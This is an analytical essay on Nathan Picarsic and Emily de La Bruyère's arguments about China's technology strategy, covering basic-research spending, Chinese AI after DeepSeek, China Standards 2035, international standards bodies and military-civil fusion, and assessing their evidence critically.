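# Nathan Picarsic on China's technology strategy and standards competition

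## Who Picarsic is, and his argument that China is not running an innovation race

Nathan Picarsic is an analyst of China's economic and technology strategy. He and Emily de La Bruyère founded Horizon Advisory, a consultancy on the geopolitics of Chinese industry, and both are senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security think tank. They write most of their work together. Since 2019 they have argued to Congress, to Pentagon weapons buyers and in the press that Americans misunderstand their technological rivalry with China, which they tend to picture as a race to invent. They say China's planners would rather take inventions from wherever they arise, apply them cheaply and on a huge scale, and control the supply chains and technical standards (the agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together) that everyone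 else needs.

If this argument is right, some common American responses look weak. Export controls protect inventions that China may not need to make first. Federal funding for basic research, which is done to understand something rather than to develop a product, may pay for discoveries that Chinese firms turn into products.

Picarsic graduated from Harvard College and later took executive courses at Harvard Business School and the Defense Acquisition University, according to *Nathan Picarsic*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biographical note for his 2021 appearance before it. The commission advises Congress. De La Bruyère holds degrees from Princeton and from Sciences Po in Paris. The two work largely from Chinese-language Five-Year Plans, ministry statistics, academic journals and doctoral dissertations. *Going on the Offensive* (de La Bruyère and Picarsic, 2026)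 shows their method most clearly. They trace a single line in a national Five-Year Plan through the more detailed plans beneath it to the ministries and institutes that receive the money. They contend that an American reader using this method could have foreseen China's hypersonic missiles years before the tests.

Neither that note nor *Nathan Picarsic*, his profile at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, names any paying client of Horizon Advisory. The profile mentions briefings to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's China Center and to government agencies. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university, supported the pair's 2020 and 2026 symposium papers through its research programme. The two regularly urge Washington to monitor Chinese companies more closely, and their firm has a business interest in such monitoring because it publishes products that do it.

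### Three terms

Military-civil fusion, which became a Chinese national strategy in 2015, is the sharing of technology, money and infrastructure between military and civilian bodies. Elsa Kania (2023), another specialist, told the same commission that parts of the strategy emulate American initiatives but that it is "more ambitious by far", covering data, capital and personnel as well as equipment. The strategy matters to Picarsic and de La Bruyère's argument because it means a Chinese company's commercial gain can become a military one.

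"Two Markets, Two Resources" is an older Chinese planning concept, dating from 1981, about using domestic and foreign markets and resources together. Picarsic and de La Bruyère read it as a plan for China to build complete and fairly insulated supply chains at home while gaining influence over everyone else's, though taken literally it describes what most trading countries do. They call the goal asymmetric dependence, meaning that the world depends more on China than China does on the world. De La Bruyère described the military consequences in a 2022 interview, Acquisition Talk's *Emily de la Bruyere on China*. She said that in a war, the United States could make far less than it thinks without Chinese inputs, while China has spare factories ready to produce more.

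The slogan is consistent with the pair's reading but does not require it. They cite the 1981 resolution of China's legislature, a 1985 article and, for the clearest statement of the idea, a 2011 article on the security of Chinese agriculture. But a government worried about food may want protection from world markets without wanting power over them. Later industrial plans that call for complete domestic supply chains are better evidence for the pair's reading than the slogan itself.

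### The July 2023 statement

De La Bruyère and Picarsic (2023) set out the diagnosis most fully in a statement for the record dated July 26, 2023. They submitted it to the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party for a hearing called "Commanding Heights". The committee lists it under additional written testimony (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). The investor Josh Wolfe, the former counterintelligence official William Evanina and Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund gave the main testimony.

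The authors think China has not moved money and attention towards basic research as its science has matured, and that it will not. They are disputing what they describe as the conventional Western analysis, in which China copies foreign technology because it is behind and will invent for itself once it catches up, as other rich countries do. If that analysis were right, the move towards basic research should follow. They give a 2019 Council on Foreign Relations report as an example of this view.

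In their own account, invention is expensive and usually fails, while a working foreign invention is comparatively easy to obtain through joint ventures, investment, recruitment, research exchanges or theft. When technology moves this freely, inventing something first brings little advantage. The rewards go to whoever applies it at scale and whoever controls the chokepoints, the materials and components that others cannot replace. China is well placed to do both because it has a large and relatively cheap workforce, a home market that foreign companies will make concessions to enter, and a state that can steer firms towards market share even when that conflicts with profit. So if the United States believes it is in an innovation race and spends heavily on basic research to win, it may be supplying its rival. They write that US policy "risks fueling China's competitive strategy".

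They write that China's reliance on foreign technology "might be" an enduring orientation, but almost immediately drop the hedge and call it "not a stopgap measure". The second claim needs much more evidence than the first.

The evidence includes quotations from Chinese writers. The most important comes from a 2011 article by Qiao Haishu (printed in the statement as Qiaohai Shu), identified as a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Qiao judged that China could not catch up with the West in invention, that betting on it was slow and risky, and that applying technology offered better odds. Hou Qiang, of an institute of Marxism in Jiangsu, wrote in 2019 of a "one-sided strategic policy in international high-tech cooperation", which the authors explain as taking technology without sharing it. Chen Jinming, of the state planning commission, wrote in 2013 that in some strategic markets,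 market share matters more than short-term profit.

De La Bruyère and Picarsic rely heavily on Qiao's article. They quote it in a slide deck, Long Term Strategy Group's *Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), in their symposium paper (2020), in *Beijing's Innovation Strategy*, and twice in the 2023 statement, in two different translations. Yet it is a single article about the industry for internet-connected devices. Qiao recommended in 2011 that China focus on application because it could not then compete in invention, which doesn't tell us what China should do once it can. Chen was closer to power, but he was writing about market share, not about where inventions come from.

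Official documents are more mixed evidence than the quotations. Western analysts often cite China's science plan for 2006 to 2020 as proof that China means to invent for itself. In the 2020 paper, the pair correctly point out that the plan's definition of "indigenous innovation" includes improving on imported technology. However, that is the last of three items in the definition, and "original innovation" is the first. The plan allows for both routes, so it does not show that Beijing had settled permanently on one.

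### What the spending figures show

Citing China's Ministry of Science and Technology, the authors write that only about 10 percent of Chinese spending on research and development (R&D) goes to basic research, and that this share has barely changed in 20 years. They write that other developed economies spend "upwards of 70 percent" on basic research "in particular fields".

One figure in that comparison is a national total, while the other covers fields that the authors never name. The sentence had already appeared in their 2020 paper, with no source for the 70 percent. In 2023 they added a footnote that undercuts the claim. Drawing on the Congressional Research Service, it puts basic and applied research together at slightly over half of US federal R&D in 2018, and development at 47 percent. Basic research alone must therefore have taken well under 70 percent, even in the federal budget,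 which leans towards basic science much more than companies do. With business spending included, the National Science Foundation put basic research at about 15 percent of all American R&D in 2021. China's statistics bureau put the Chinese share at between 6 and 7 percent in 2022, lower than the authors' own figure. China does spend a smaller share on basic research than the United States, but the American share is a little over twice the Chinese one, rather than the seven times that a reader could easily infer from the statement.

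The authors concede that Chinese statistics should be taken with "a grain of salt", that the figures are hard to check independently, and that Chinese categories do not match the usual definitions of basic and applied research. They maintain that trends and ratios may still be informative.

The trend supports their argument less than they suppose, because they also report that China's total spending on science and technology rose dramatically over the same two decades. If basic research kept a constant share of that total, spending on it must have grown about as quickly. So if the 2020 paper is right about the share, its finding of "little concomitant increase" in basic research cannot be true of the amount spent. The conventional view would predict a shift in the balance of spending towards basic science, and the flat share supports their narrower point that no such shift had occurred.

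They cite China's national science prizes as support. The ministry awarded some 200 a year between 2000 and 2020, most for work they class as experimental development and the fewest for basic research. The 2020 paper gives counts for two years, with 38 of 225 prizes in the basic category in 2018 and 46 of 239 in 2019. These shares, roughly 17 and 19 percent, are higher than basic research's share of the money. They reply that China's "basic" category is not the American one, so even these counts understate how much the prizes favour applied work. They may be right, but the number of prizes in a category does not show its prestige, since the rarest award may be the one scientists most want. They also offer no other country's prizes for comparison.

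Their 2026 paper complicates the picture further. It describes 16 "major projects" that Beijing launched in 2006, among them advanced chips, large aircraft and hypersonic vehicles. Chinese sources trace the aircraft project to Israel's decision in 2000 to stop cooperating on early-warning planes. They say Microsoft hastened the launch of a project on chips and software when it blacked out the screens of people using pirated Windows in 2008. In both cases China built at home after a foreign supplier let it down, which is roughly what one would expect on the conventional view. The hypersonic project is even harder to reconcile with Picarsic's argument, because it produced missiles that, according to the paper, surprised the United States. A follower that depends on other people's inventions should not often be able to do that.

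### De La Bruyère's Senate testimony and the question of American research

De La Bruyère presented the argument to the Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship on July 23, 2025. The testimony draws on joint papers with Picarsic, but he is not among the three witnesses listed in the printed record of the hearing, *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (2026).

Her written version of the argument, *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2025), has better examples than the 2023 statement. The most convincing is solar power. She writes that the first practical solar cell came from Bell Labs in New Jersey, and that China now has some 90 percent of the global solar supply chain. She also describes how China can gain access to technology through ordinary business. In the early 2000s the drug company Eli Lilly, attracted by low costs and government incentives,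 set up a research contractor in Shanghai. Other multinationals followed, and some of their employees went on to found Chinese competitors.

Her one substantial change is to say that China, besides applying other people's technology, places "targeted and risk-adjusted bets" in fields where being first could decide the outcome, such as materials science. This is more plausible than the 2023 version but harder to test, because Chinese copying and Chinese breakthroughs now both fit the theory unless someone specifies beforehand which fields China will try to lead and which it will not.

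The other two witnesses accepted much of her description but drew a different conclusion. William Hannas, a former CIA officer at Georgetown University, said that China has long been weak in theoretical discovery and excels at commercializing "what anybody in the world finds". He described a state system for collecting foreign science that employs about 100,000 people. But he said that rebuilding American research, entrepreneurship and productive capacity was "the only sure way out". Sujai Shivakumar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies agreed that rivals can take American ideas and develop them, and asked for a surge in federal research funding and help bringing the results to market.

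Their position exposes a gap in the argument about basic research. Published science is as open to American firms as to Chinese ones. If Chinese firms make better use of it, the problem is in America's factories, financing and training, and spending less on research would not fix those. De La Bruyère and Picarsic want the emphasis moved to application and to defending the American market, and they do not call for research cuts. But taken alone, the claim that research spending helps China could suggest that cuts are needed. A Fox News opinion article about the lessons of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, warns instead that America's lead in fundamental research has been eroding for years.

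In the 2022 interview, the host, Eric Lofgren, asked de La Bruyère about China's empty cities and doubtful overseas loans. She granted the duplication and inefficiency, but compared the approach to throwing paint at a wall and said that enough of it hits the target. She added that observers had predicted failure for a decade while China had grown more powerful. That is a fair reply to anyone forecasting collapse, but it doesn't establish that the gains were worth the cost or that the state's direction produced them.

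### The case of Chinese AI

Artificial intelligence is a good test because both theories lead to predictions about it and the pair have published positions on it. They said little about AI at first. The 2019 slides list "proprietary learning datasets for weapons system AI", meaning training data that the Pentagon would keep to itself, among possible American responses to China. AI became a main subject for them only after January 2025, when DeepSeek released a chatbot that performed about as well as leading American ones at a fraction of the cost.

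Within weeks they had published a paper on it, the Hinrich Foundation's *What DeepSeek taught us about the gaps in US tech strategy* (2025). They saw DeepSeek as confirming their argument, because American controls on advanced chips had not stopped the company and had pushed Chinese firms towards cheaper hardware and different designs. Success, they wrote, may depend on who can apply a capability at scale, not on who develops it first. By October they were blunter, writing in an opinion article, the Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), that the AI contest "is not a race, where moving fastest matters" but a fight, in which size matters. They expect low prices to spread Chinese platforms until farm drones, robotaxis and factories around the world run on them, which would give Beijing a say in how information is ranked and used. They want Washington to close the American market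 to Chinese AI and to embrace open-source technology, which anyone may use and adapt, within that market. Picarsic appears to have published nothing on AI safety or the danger of people losing control of AI systems.

The open-source advice seems to conflict with the rest of the argument. If China is especially good at absorbing whatever is openly available, publishing more American technology would seem to give it more to absorb. The pair answer that secrecy has failed anyway, so America may as well benefit from wide adoption and restrict access to its customers instead. This works only if market barriers are more effective than technology controls have been. They might be at home, but they would do little in countries where American and Chinese products compete freely.

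Events since then have borne out part of the forecast. By late 2026 Chinese laboratories were making the best open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, while the best American models remained some months ahead. Futurism, reporting on a Stanford survey, gives the top American model a lead of 2.7 percent in March 2026, after private investors had put $258.9 billion into American AI in a year and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI. Those sums leave out Chinese state money, so the true difference is smaller. Even so, the pair would have predicted that so much more spending would buy only a narrow lead. DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026) also describes a division of labour close to theirs, with American companies at the frontier and China offering popular, cheaper models and planning an economy that runs on AI.

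Their account of where Chinese AI comes from has held up less well. In February 2025 they credited DeepSeek with "cost-cutting innovation". In October they attributed its success to "distillation", training one model on the outputs of another, and no longer mentioned innovation. Thomas Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute similarly writes that Chinese AI relies heavily on American technology, data and expertise. Other analysts disagree. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's success to many small advances in software and training, combined with sophisticated chips it obtained through gaps and delays in American export rules. According to the Hoover Institution, more than half of DeepSeek's researchers trained entirely in China. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* concludes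 that Chinese developers can innovate as well as imitate.

On balance, the evidence suggests that China is both pushing hard to apply technology and inventing its own. Chinese laboratories build on American work and American chips, but they also do original research with people educated in China. The pair open their October article with a Chinese advance, a very large supercomputer modelled on the brain, which is an odd example to use in arguing that China is not trying to develop the best AI.

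Picarsic and de La Bruyère also disagree with much of Washington about whether being first matters. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the belief spread through US policy circles that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people) would arrive soon and suddenly, and give whoever had it first lasting dominance. If so, a lead of some months could be worth almost any sum. In written testimony for the House select committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to such a system. Picarsic and de La Bruyère assume that it does not, and that AI will behave like solar panels, with the returns going to whoever deploys it most widely. De La Bruyère's Senate testimony allows that the first mover can win outright in some fields,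 but she treats AI as a matter of price and scale, and neither she nor Picarsic has explained why AI would not be one of those fields.

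## What he and de La Bruyère made of China Standards 2035

China Standards 2035 was a Chinese research project, begun in 2018, on the country's long-term strategy for technical standards. Picarsic and de La Bruyère presented it to Americans as a plan to write the rules for the next generation of technology. Whether that reading is right depends on what Chinese officials wanted from the project and how much power a standard gives to the people who write it.

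### How standards bring money and influence

Much of the world's formal standard-setting happens in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers electrical equipment. Each country belongs through a single national body. Committees of engineers draft a text, argue over it until they broadly agree, and send it to the national bodies for a vote. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency, so its members are governments, but companies also join its study groups. Mobile-phone standards come mostly from an industry forum, the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), where companies send their engineers.

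Companies are generally free to ignore the resulting standard, but doing so is often impractical. *China and the New Geopolitics of Technical Standardization* (Seaman, 2020), a paper for the French think tank Ifri, explains that World Trade Organization rules treat ISO and IEC standards as reference points, which helps those standards spread. And a phone that doesn't follow the network's standard won't connect to it.

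5G, the current generation of mobile networks, shows where the money comes from. Radio signals pick up errors in transit, so the sender adds extra bits that let the receiver correct them. In 2009 the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan published an efficient method for this, called polar codes. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei developed the idea, patented its own improvements and took the method to 3GPP. The forum adopted polar codes for 5G's control channels, which carry instructions telling a phone when and how to transmit. ORCA's *Shaping Next Generation Technology* dates the approval to 2018. 3GPP chose a rival method for the data itself.

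Anyone who makes a 5G phone must now use polar codes and needs a licence for any patent essential to them. Owners of these "standard-essential" patents normally promise to license them on fair and reasonable terms, which limits what they can charge but still earns them income. Huawei also had a head start in designing equipment around polar codes, and it can trade its patents for access to other companies'.

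This example fits Picarsic's general argument because a Chinese company profited by applying what a foreigner had published. But 5G contains many patented techniques, and the ranking of their owners depends on the measure. MLex (2026) reports that Huawei leads in the scale of its patents and its participation in standards work, while the American company Qualcomm has more technical influence per patent family.

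China has an ordinary commercial reason to want more of this business. Seaman says its failure to get competitive technology into earlier mobile standards cost it tens of billions of dollars in royalties, and War on the Rocks' *The Measure of a Country* describes the licensing fees Chinese firms still paid in 2020 as enormous. De La Bruyère and Picarsic think Beijing's aims go well beyond avoiding these fees.

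### The case they made in 2020

De La Bruyère gave the fullest early statement on China Standards 2035 on March 5, 2020, when she testified to the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing about Chinese trains and buses. In *Testimony of Emily de La Bruyere*, de La Bruyère (2020) argued that Made in China 2025, the industrial programme Beijing launched in 2015, sought a monopoly over the critical physical components of global industry. She described China Standards 2035 as the next step, "Beijing's plan for dominance over global rules". For further discussion she referred the senators to "Game of Phones", an article on 5G standards that she and Picarsic had published in 2019.

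She argues that subsidies let Chinese companies underprice their competitors, and that American cities come to depend on their buses and other vehicles. Because "smart" vehicles and railways collect data and need networks, their supplier also gains a position in those networks. She quotes Chinese planning language about a "global smart grid", a "global transportation system" and a logistics platform, all linked by the Internet of Things, meaning machines and equipment that exchange data. She reasons that because Beijing directs the suppliers, this asymmetric dependence would let it first see the information passing through these systems, and later shape it and use it for coercion.

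The quotations show ambition more clearly than a workable method, and one of them has a doubtful source. De La Bruyère attributes to 2018 State Council guidelines a passage about a railway network that will extend to "even the world" and dominate air, sea and road transport. Her footnote cites an article whose Chinese title is about the refrigerated freight market. The words may still be the State Council's, but a claim this large needs a better citation. Similarly, her 2021 essay for the Hinrich Foundation, *China's quest to shape the world through standards setting*, opens with a line from a provincial newspaper, the *Zhejiang Daily*, that whoever obtains the standards "gains the world".

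That essay is more useful on the range of Beijing's interests, which include farm produce in Central Asia, electric-vehicle charging, quantum computing and new materials. She also identifies trade agreements and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, as channels for spreading standards.

Stronger evidence of intent was available in *Beijing's Promotion of PRC Technical Standards* (Bowen, 2020), which cites speeches in which Xi Jinping reportedly called standards the "first chess move" of global expansion. Bowen, an analyst at the firm Pointe Bello, also quotes a 2015 State Council plan for China to take a leading role in half of all international standards by the end of 2016. China was far from that goal. By October 2018, according to a Chinese standards institute cited in the same testimony, the country had published 425 ISO or IEC standards in total. ISO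 alone issues well over a thousand a year, so leading half of them would have meant more than 425 in a single year.

On AI and the Internet of Things, Picarsic and de La Bruyère read Chinese motives much as a Chinese official described them in public. At the start of the project, Dai Hong of the Standardization Administration of China said that global standards for AI, big data and cloud computing were still forming, so the time was right to act, Asia Times reported. De La Bruyère told CNBC in April 2020 that the leaders in the new technologies "are yet to be determined" and concluded that power in the world was "up for grabs". Her conclusion goes further than Dai's remarks, which described an opening for Chinese industry standards.

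### Whether they found it first

Picarsic's profile at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) calls his work "the first Western analysis to document" the China Standards 2035 "national plan". An FDD press release (2020) credits both him and de La Bruyère.

Europeans had documented the project by 2018. The Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), a post that keeps European bodies informed about Chinese standards, issued a note on the project's launch. The note, which Seaman dates to May 2018, named the project's leaders, listed its four research subjects, including civil-military standards, and gave January 2020 as the deadline for the final report. In his own paper, from January 2020, Seaman devotes a section to the project and calls its military component worrying.

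Bowen's testimony is weaker evidence against the claim because it is dated March 6, 2020, a day after de La Bruyère's. He had written it for a hearing on Chinese norms and standards, but the pandemic postponed the hearing, so the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took the evidence in writing, according to its record, *A 'China Model?'* (2020). The pair's 2019 article also came before Seaman's paper, but not before the SESEC note, so the biography is wrong unless "analysis" excludes a factual report. They could more safely claim to have been among the first to tell American politicians that the project was a strategic threat.

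The words "national plan" are a bigger problem. De La Bruyère told the senators that planning had finished in January and that the strategy would probably appear in March, but only a research study had finished, and the government had not yet adopted a strategy. The title of the official notice she cites refers to the concluding meeting of one research project and to another project, on "National Standardization Development Strategy Research". At that meeting, on January 14, the team presented its plans for a second phase of research, according to SESEC's *China Standards 2035* (2021).

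Others made the same mistake about timing. Bowen expected a launch in early 2020, though he called the project a "nascent action plan" and hedged about its aims. In *Power is 'up for grabs'*, Kharpal (2020) told CNBC's readers to expect a 15-year blueprint that year. A South China Morning Post article, *China Standards 2035*, later described the blueprint as "published at the end of 2020". The Standardization Administration actually issued a routine list of the year's work, in March 2020. According to a Chinese commentary translated in Finadium's *China Standards 2035 are the "real key" to Sino-US tech competition*, few Chinese media noticed the list, while readers abroad studied it closely. The commentator still agreed with the foreign readers about the stakes, and wrote of a struggle for dominance of international rules.

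### From the research project to the 2021 Outline

The researchers spent much of their time on domestic problems. SESEC (2019) reported that they visited more than 20 provinces, talked to 100 companies and consulted the American, German, British and French standards bodies. China then had five kinds of standard (national, sectoral, local, association and enterprise), and the draft proposed keeping only national standards and those written by industry associations. The draft also called for more Chinese participation in international committees.

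Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) write in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, that ministries and local standards bureaus fiercely resisted the proposals because they saw them as taking away their power to set standards. This resistance complicates any account of a single Chinese strategy that companies and agencies carry out together.

The strategy itself appeared in October 2021 as the National Standardization Development Outline, issued by the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. The Diplomat's *What's Behind China's New National Standardization Outline Document* (2022) calls it the first official document on China's standards ambitions for the coming decade. Its goals for 2025 begin with a move away from government-driven standards, in the English translation, CSET's *National Standardization Development Outline*,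 by a Georgetown University research centre. The numerical targets were these:

- align 85 percent of Chinese standards with international ones;
- have half of state research projects on key shared technologies produce results usable in standards, a target that the state-run Global Times also reported;
- set up more than 50 "standards innovation bases";
- cut the average time for writing a national standard to under 18 months.

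Progress on the first target is hard to judge even with official figures. Sheehan and colleagues warn that officials can easily manipulate what counts as an international standard and as alignment. Seaman had already found that the official adoption rate for ISO and IEC standards was 79 percent but the effective rate was roughly 50, because Chinese bodies often alter the texts before adopting them. If the starting point was 79, 85 was a modest goal. If it was 50, a report of success in 2025 would need careful checking. The innovation bases were already behind schedule when the Outline appeared. Seaman reports that the Standardization Administration hoped for up to 60 of them by 2020, while the Outline set a target of a little over 50 by 2025.

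Sheehan and colleagues read the Outline as a nudge towards a larger role for industry. They do not see this as liberalization, since the Party was tightening its control over technology companies at the same time. No government employs enough engineers to write all the standards a modern economy needs, so Beijing has to rely on companies for useful standards. This is compatible with de La Bruyère's account of companies working towards state goals, but it makes her view that Beijing already directs the work from above harder to defend.

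### How much influence China has gained

Naomi Wilson of the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade association, wrote the most direct criticism of the alarm over the project. In *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination*, she argues that international standards are voluntary and that committees adopt them by consensus, so drafting more of them does not by itself shape the next generation of technology. She thinks policymakers have mistaken quantity for quality. Beijing pays companies according to how many submissions they make, and some of these are hardly standards proposals. She compares Made in China 2025 to a pre-game motivational speech and expects China Standards 2035 to be similar.

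Wilson is right about quantity. Seaman found a rush of applications for association standards after China began paying applicants just for filing. She is less convincing on voluntariness, at least for networks, since a manufacturer cannot sell 5G phones without adopting 5G standards. The Outline was also more than a speech. The International Trade Administration's *China National Standardization Development* notes that the Outline calls for government subsidies, especially for standards in emerging technologies, and Sheehan and colleagues expected the usual burst of activity as officials and companies competed to show results.

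Much of the evidence for Chinese influence is counts of people and posts. In 2019 China held 79 secretariats of ISO committees, 17 of them shared with other countries, and 10 at the IEC. It had the third-highest participation in ISO committees, after France and Britain. By 2020 Chinese nationals headed the ITU and the IEC, and another had recently finished a term as president of ISO. Seaman, who gives most of these figures, still judged that China's influence had grown only slowly. The counts are also inconsistent, since he found no Chinese chair of an ITU study group while Bowen names a Huawei employee as chairman of one.

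Posts in standards bodies matter if the people who hold them can influence decisions. The Asia Society Policy Institute's *Stacking the Deck* concludes that Beijing has become much better at winning approval for its own proposals and at resisting those it dislikes. Chinese participants have also reportedly been forced to vote for Huawei's proposals, which would break the rule that the best technology should win. Sheehan and colleagues take these reports seriously but say it is unclear how common this pressure is. Bruer and Brake (2021) found in *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* that the standards bodies appeared to be working well, but also thought American wariness was justified.

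LeidenAsiaCentre's *China's Role in Digital Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2021) describes the risks to the West as "more asserted than they are demonstrated". That description fits de La Bruyère's 2020 testimony, which argues mostly by inference from a subsidized bus to control over information. By 2023 many in Washington shared her view. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described a "master narrative" in which China was taking over standards bodies in pursuit of technological domination, and granted that parts of it seemed true.

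The case for concern is stronger now. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*, a Dutch study from 2025, puts less weight on numbers than on coordination. Chinese policy now aims to develop national and international standards together, so that national standards can become international ones and vice versa, and links both to industrial policy and the Belt and Road. A country that has already built an industry around its own standard can offer foreign committees a working product with a supply chain behind it. If China has the good technology, Wilson's observation that only good technology wins is less reassuring.

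Standards can also spread without a committee. By 2018 China had signed 45 standards cooperation documents with bodies in 32 countries. Kenya's railway from Mombasa to Nairobi uses Chinese standards. According to Bowen, China financed 90 percent of it, and the state-owned train maker CRRC won the contract for trains and maintenance. The railway is the best support for de La Bruyère's argument that infrastructure carries standards with it. It makes Kenya more dependent on Chinese suppliers, but that is much less than control over "global movement", the phrase she used in the Senate.

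"New IP", a Chinese proposal to replace the internet's basic protocols, was the clearest attempt to put political control into a standard. China shelved it after fierce Western opposition, according to AEI's *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will*. AEI regards it as a design for surveillance and censorship. DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* (2025) warns that the idea survives in ITU study groups and that China could use the 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference, which it will host, to advance its agenda. But that conference allocates radio frequencies, and other parts of the ITU handle internet protocols. DFRLab also points to Chinese officials in senior ITU posts, though an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has led the agency since January 2023.

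### Standards for AI, and the American reply

Beijing has treated AI standards as a priority. Zhuang, in *China plans leading role in global AI race*, describes a three-year programme covering AI standards and computing power. *China's Growing Influence over the Rules of the Digital Road* finds that Chinese submissions and office-holders have increased in digital standards bodies, and reports the same trend in emerging technologies. According to ORCA, China introduced three standards for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, at the ITU in July 2024.

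AI standards seem less likely to give China the power that de La Bruyère feared. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, but the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and each country has one vote however many experts it sends. Much of the committee's work concerns terminology, risk management and testing, which do not earn royalties the way polar codes do. Companies have set some of AI's most widely used technical conventions themselves. The American company Anthropic, for example, introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data, in 2024. If Chinese models spread as widely as Picarsic and de La Bruyère expect, China could gain more influence through such conventions than through ISO.

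The pair's usual remedy, closing the American market to Chinese suppliers, is clearly useful against subsidized buses but much less so in a standards committee, where restrictions can even keep Americans away. After Washington put Huawei on an export blacklist in 2019, American companies were unsure whether they could legally discuss technology with it at standards meetings, so the Commerce Department issued a rule in June 2020 confirming that they could. Sheehan and colleagues advise against excluding Chinese participants. They prefer that standards bodies tighten their voting procedures and that governments support companies that take part.

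The Biden administration published a national strategy for standards in critical technologies in 2023. The Trump administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and its AI Action Plan and executive orders direct the State and Commerce departments to promote standards that reflect democratic values, AEI reports. In September 2025, DFRLab wrote that the United States was still barely present at the ITU. Bruer and Brake had asked in 2021 for money to help American companies attend, but the directive to State and Commerce does not pay for engineers' time.

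## Military-civil fusion and the Pentagon's list of Chinese companies

In their work on standards, Picarsic and de La Bruyère treat a subsidized Chinese train as a way to spread Chinese rules. They also treat it as part of military-civil fusion, which they describe as a strategy to combine military and commercial power, even if the train runs in an American city and carries only commuters. Other specialists mostly use "fusion" to mean the ways China's armed forces draw on civilian industry. Picarsic and de La Bruyère's broader definition affects which companies the Pentagon should watch.

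The pair apply it most fully in FDD's *Defusing Military-Civil Fusion* (2021), a monograph about the US Defense Department's public list of Chinese companies with military ties.

### How the strategy developed

Chinese leaders have tried for decades to join the defence industry to the civilian economy, which suggests they have found it difficult. From 1978, Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Picarsic and de La Bruyère trace the term "military-civil fusion" to Hu Jintao in the late 1990s, when he was a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. A Party congress formally called for such a strategy in 2007, when Hu was leader, and Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015.

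McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, write that Deng wanted the arms makers to help the civilian economy, while Xi wants to integrate the two so that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) can use commercial technology and private companies can compete for its contracts.

Xi built a large bureaucracy to carry out military-civil fusion. Almost every provincial and municipal government set up a fusion committee under Party officials, according to an analyst quoted in War on the Rocks. "Demonstration bases" encourage companies to share resources in fields from aerospace to biomedicine. Working for the PLA is still slow and expensive. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai report that the necessary licences can take several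 years and cost a million yuan, about $141,000. Companies with foreign investors could not normally get them at the time.

Beijing now uses the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues do not know why, but they think the goals for the defence sector have stayed the same.

### Civilian power as an output

U.S. policymakers usually worry that the PLA will get technology that a university or drone maker developed for civilian use. Picarsic and de La Bruyère started with the same concern. Long Term Strategy Group's slides for their 2019 talk at the Naval Postgraduate School quote a Chinese source explaining that military cooperation abroad runs into limits on advanced technology, while private business can obtain it "with fewer restrictions". The slides recommend a "high-tech blockade" and isolated research environments for critical fields. *How to Beat China's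 Military-Civil Fusion* (2020), published in The American Interest, also used the phrase "high-tech blockade" but called for further measures, including efforts aimed at China's vulnerabilities.

In the 2021 monograph, the pair write that Beijing "also fuses outputs". An output here is a position that a Chinese company has won in the world, such as supplying the spare parts a railway needs or a data network that foreign businesses rely on. Beijing can use that position to gather information or pressure another government, so the position adds to China's power even if no technology passes to the army.

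The authors name supply chains, media, overseas infrastructure and data networks as four such levers. They write that each "might" give Beijing influence, but state as fact that Beijing fuses outputs. The examples show what China could do with its companies' positions, but not that it runs those companies for that purpose.

De La Bruyère (2021) looked for more direct evidence in a paper of her own, *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics*. It examined the Rapid Response Teams, small offices that find commercial technology for the Chinese military. The first opened in Shenzhen in 2018, and others followed in Chongqing and Dalian. She collected 57 of their requests for technology and six competitions. Of these 63 projects, 17 concerned autonomy and guidance, and another 17 sensing and networks.

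Her main evidence about outputs comes from two of the competitions. In one, teams had to keep video and voice links running between buildings, streets and underground passages. In the other, Ground Sentinel, they worked on software to recognize faces, suspicious objects and dangerous behaviour in a city centre. Military bodies ran both contests in civilian settings with commercial technology, and she concludes that China intends to project power in civilian domains as well as military ones.

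But armies also need to communicate in cities, so the first contest may have had an ordinary military purpose. Ground Sentinel fits her reading better, because the organizers preferred entrants who had already worked for state security systems. Even so, it suggests surveillance at home, not leverage abroad. She acknowledges the programme is small.

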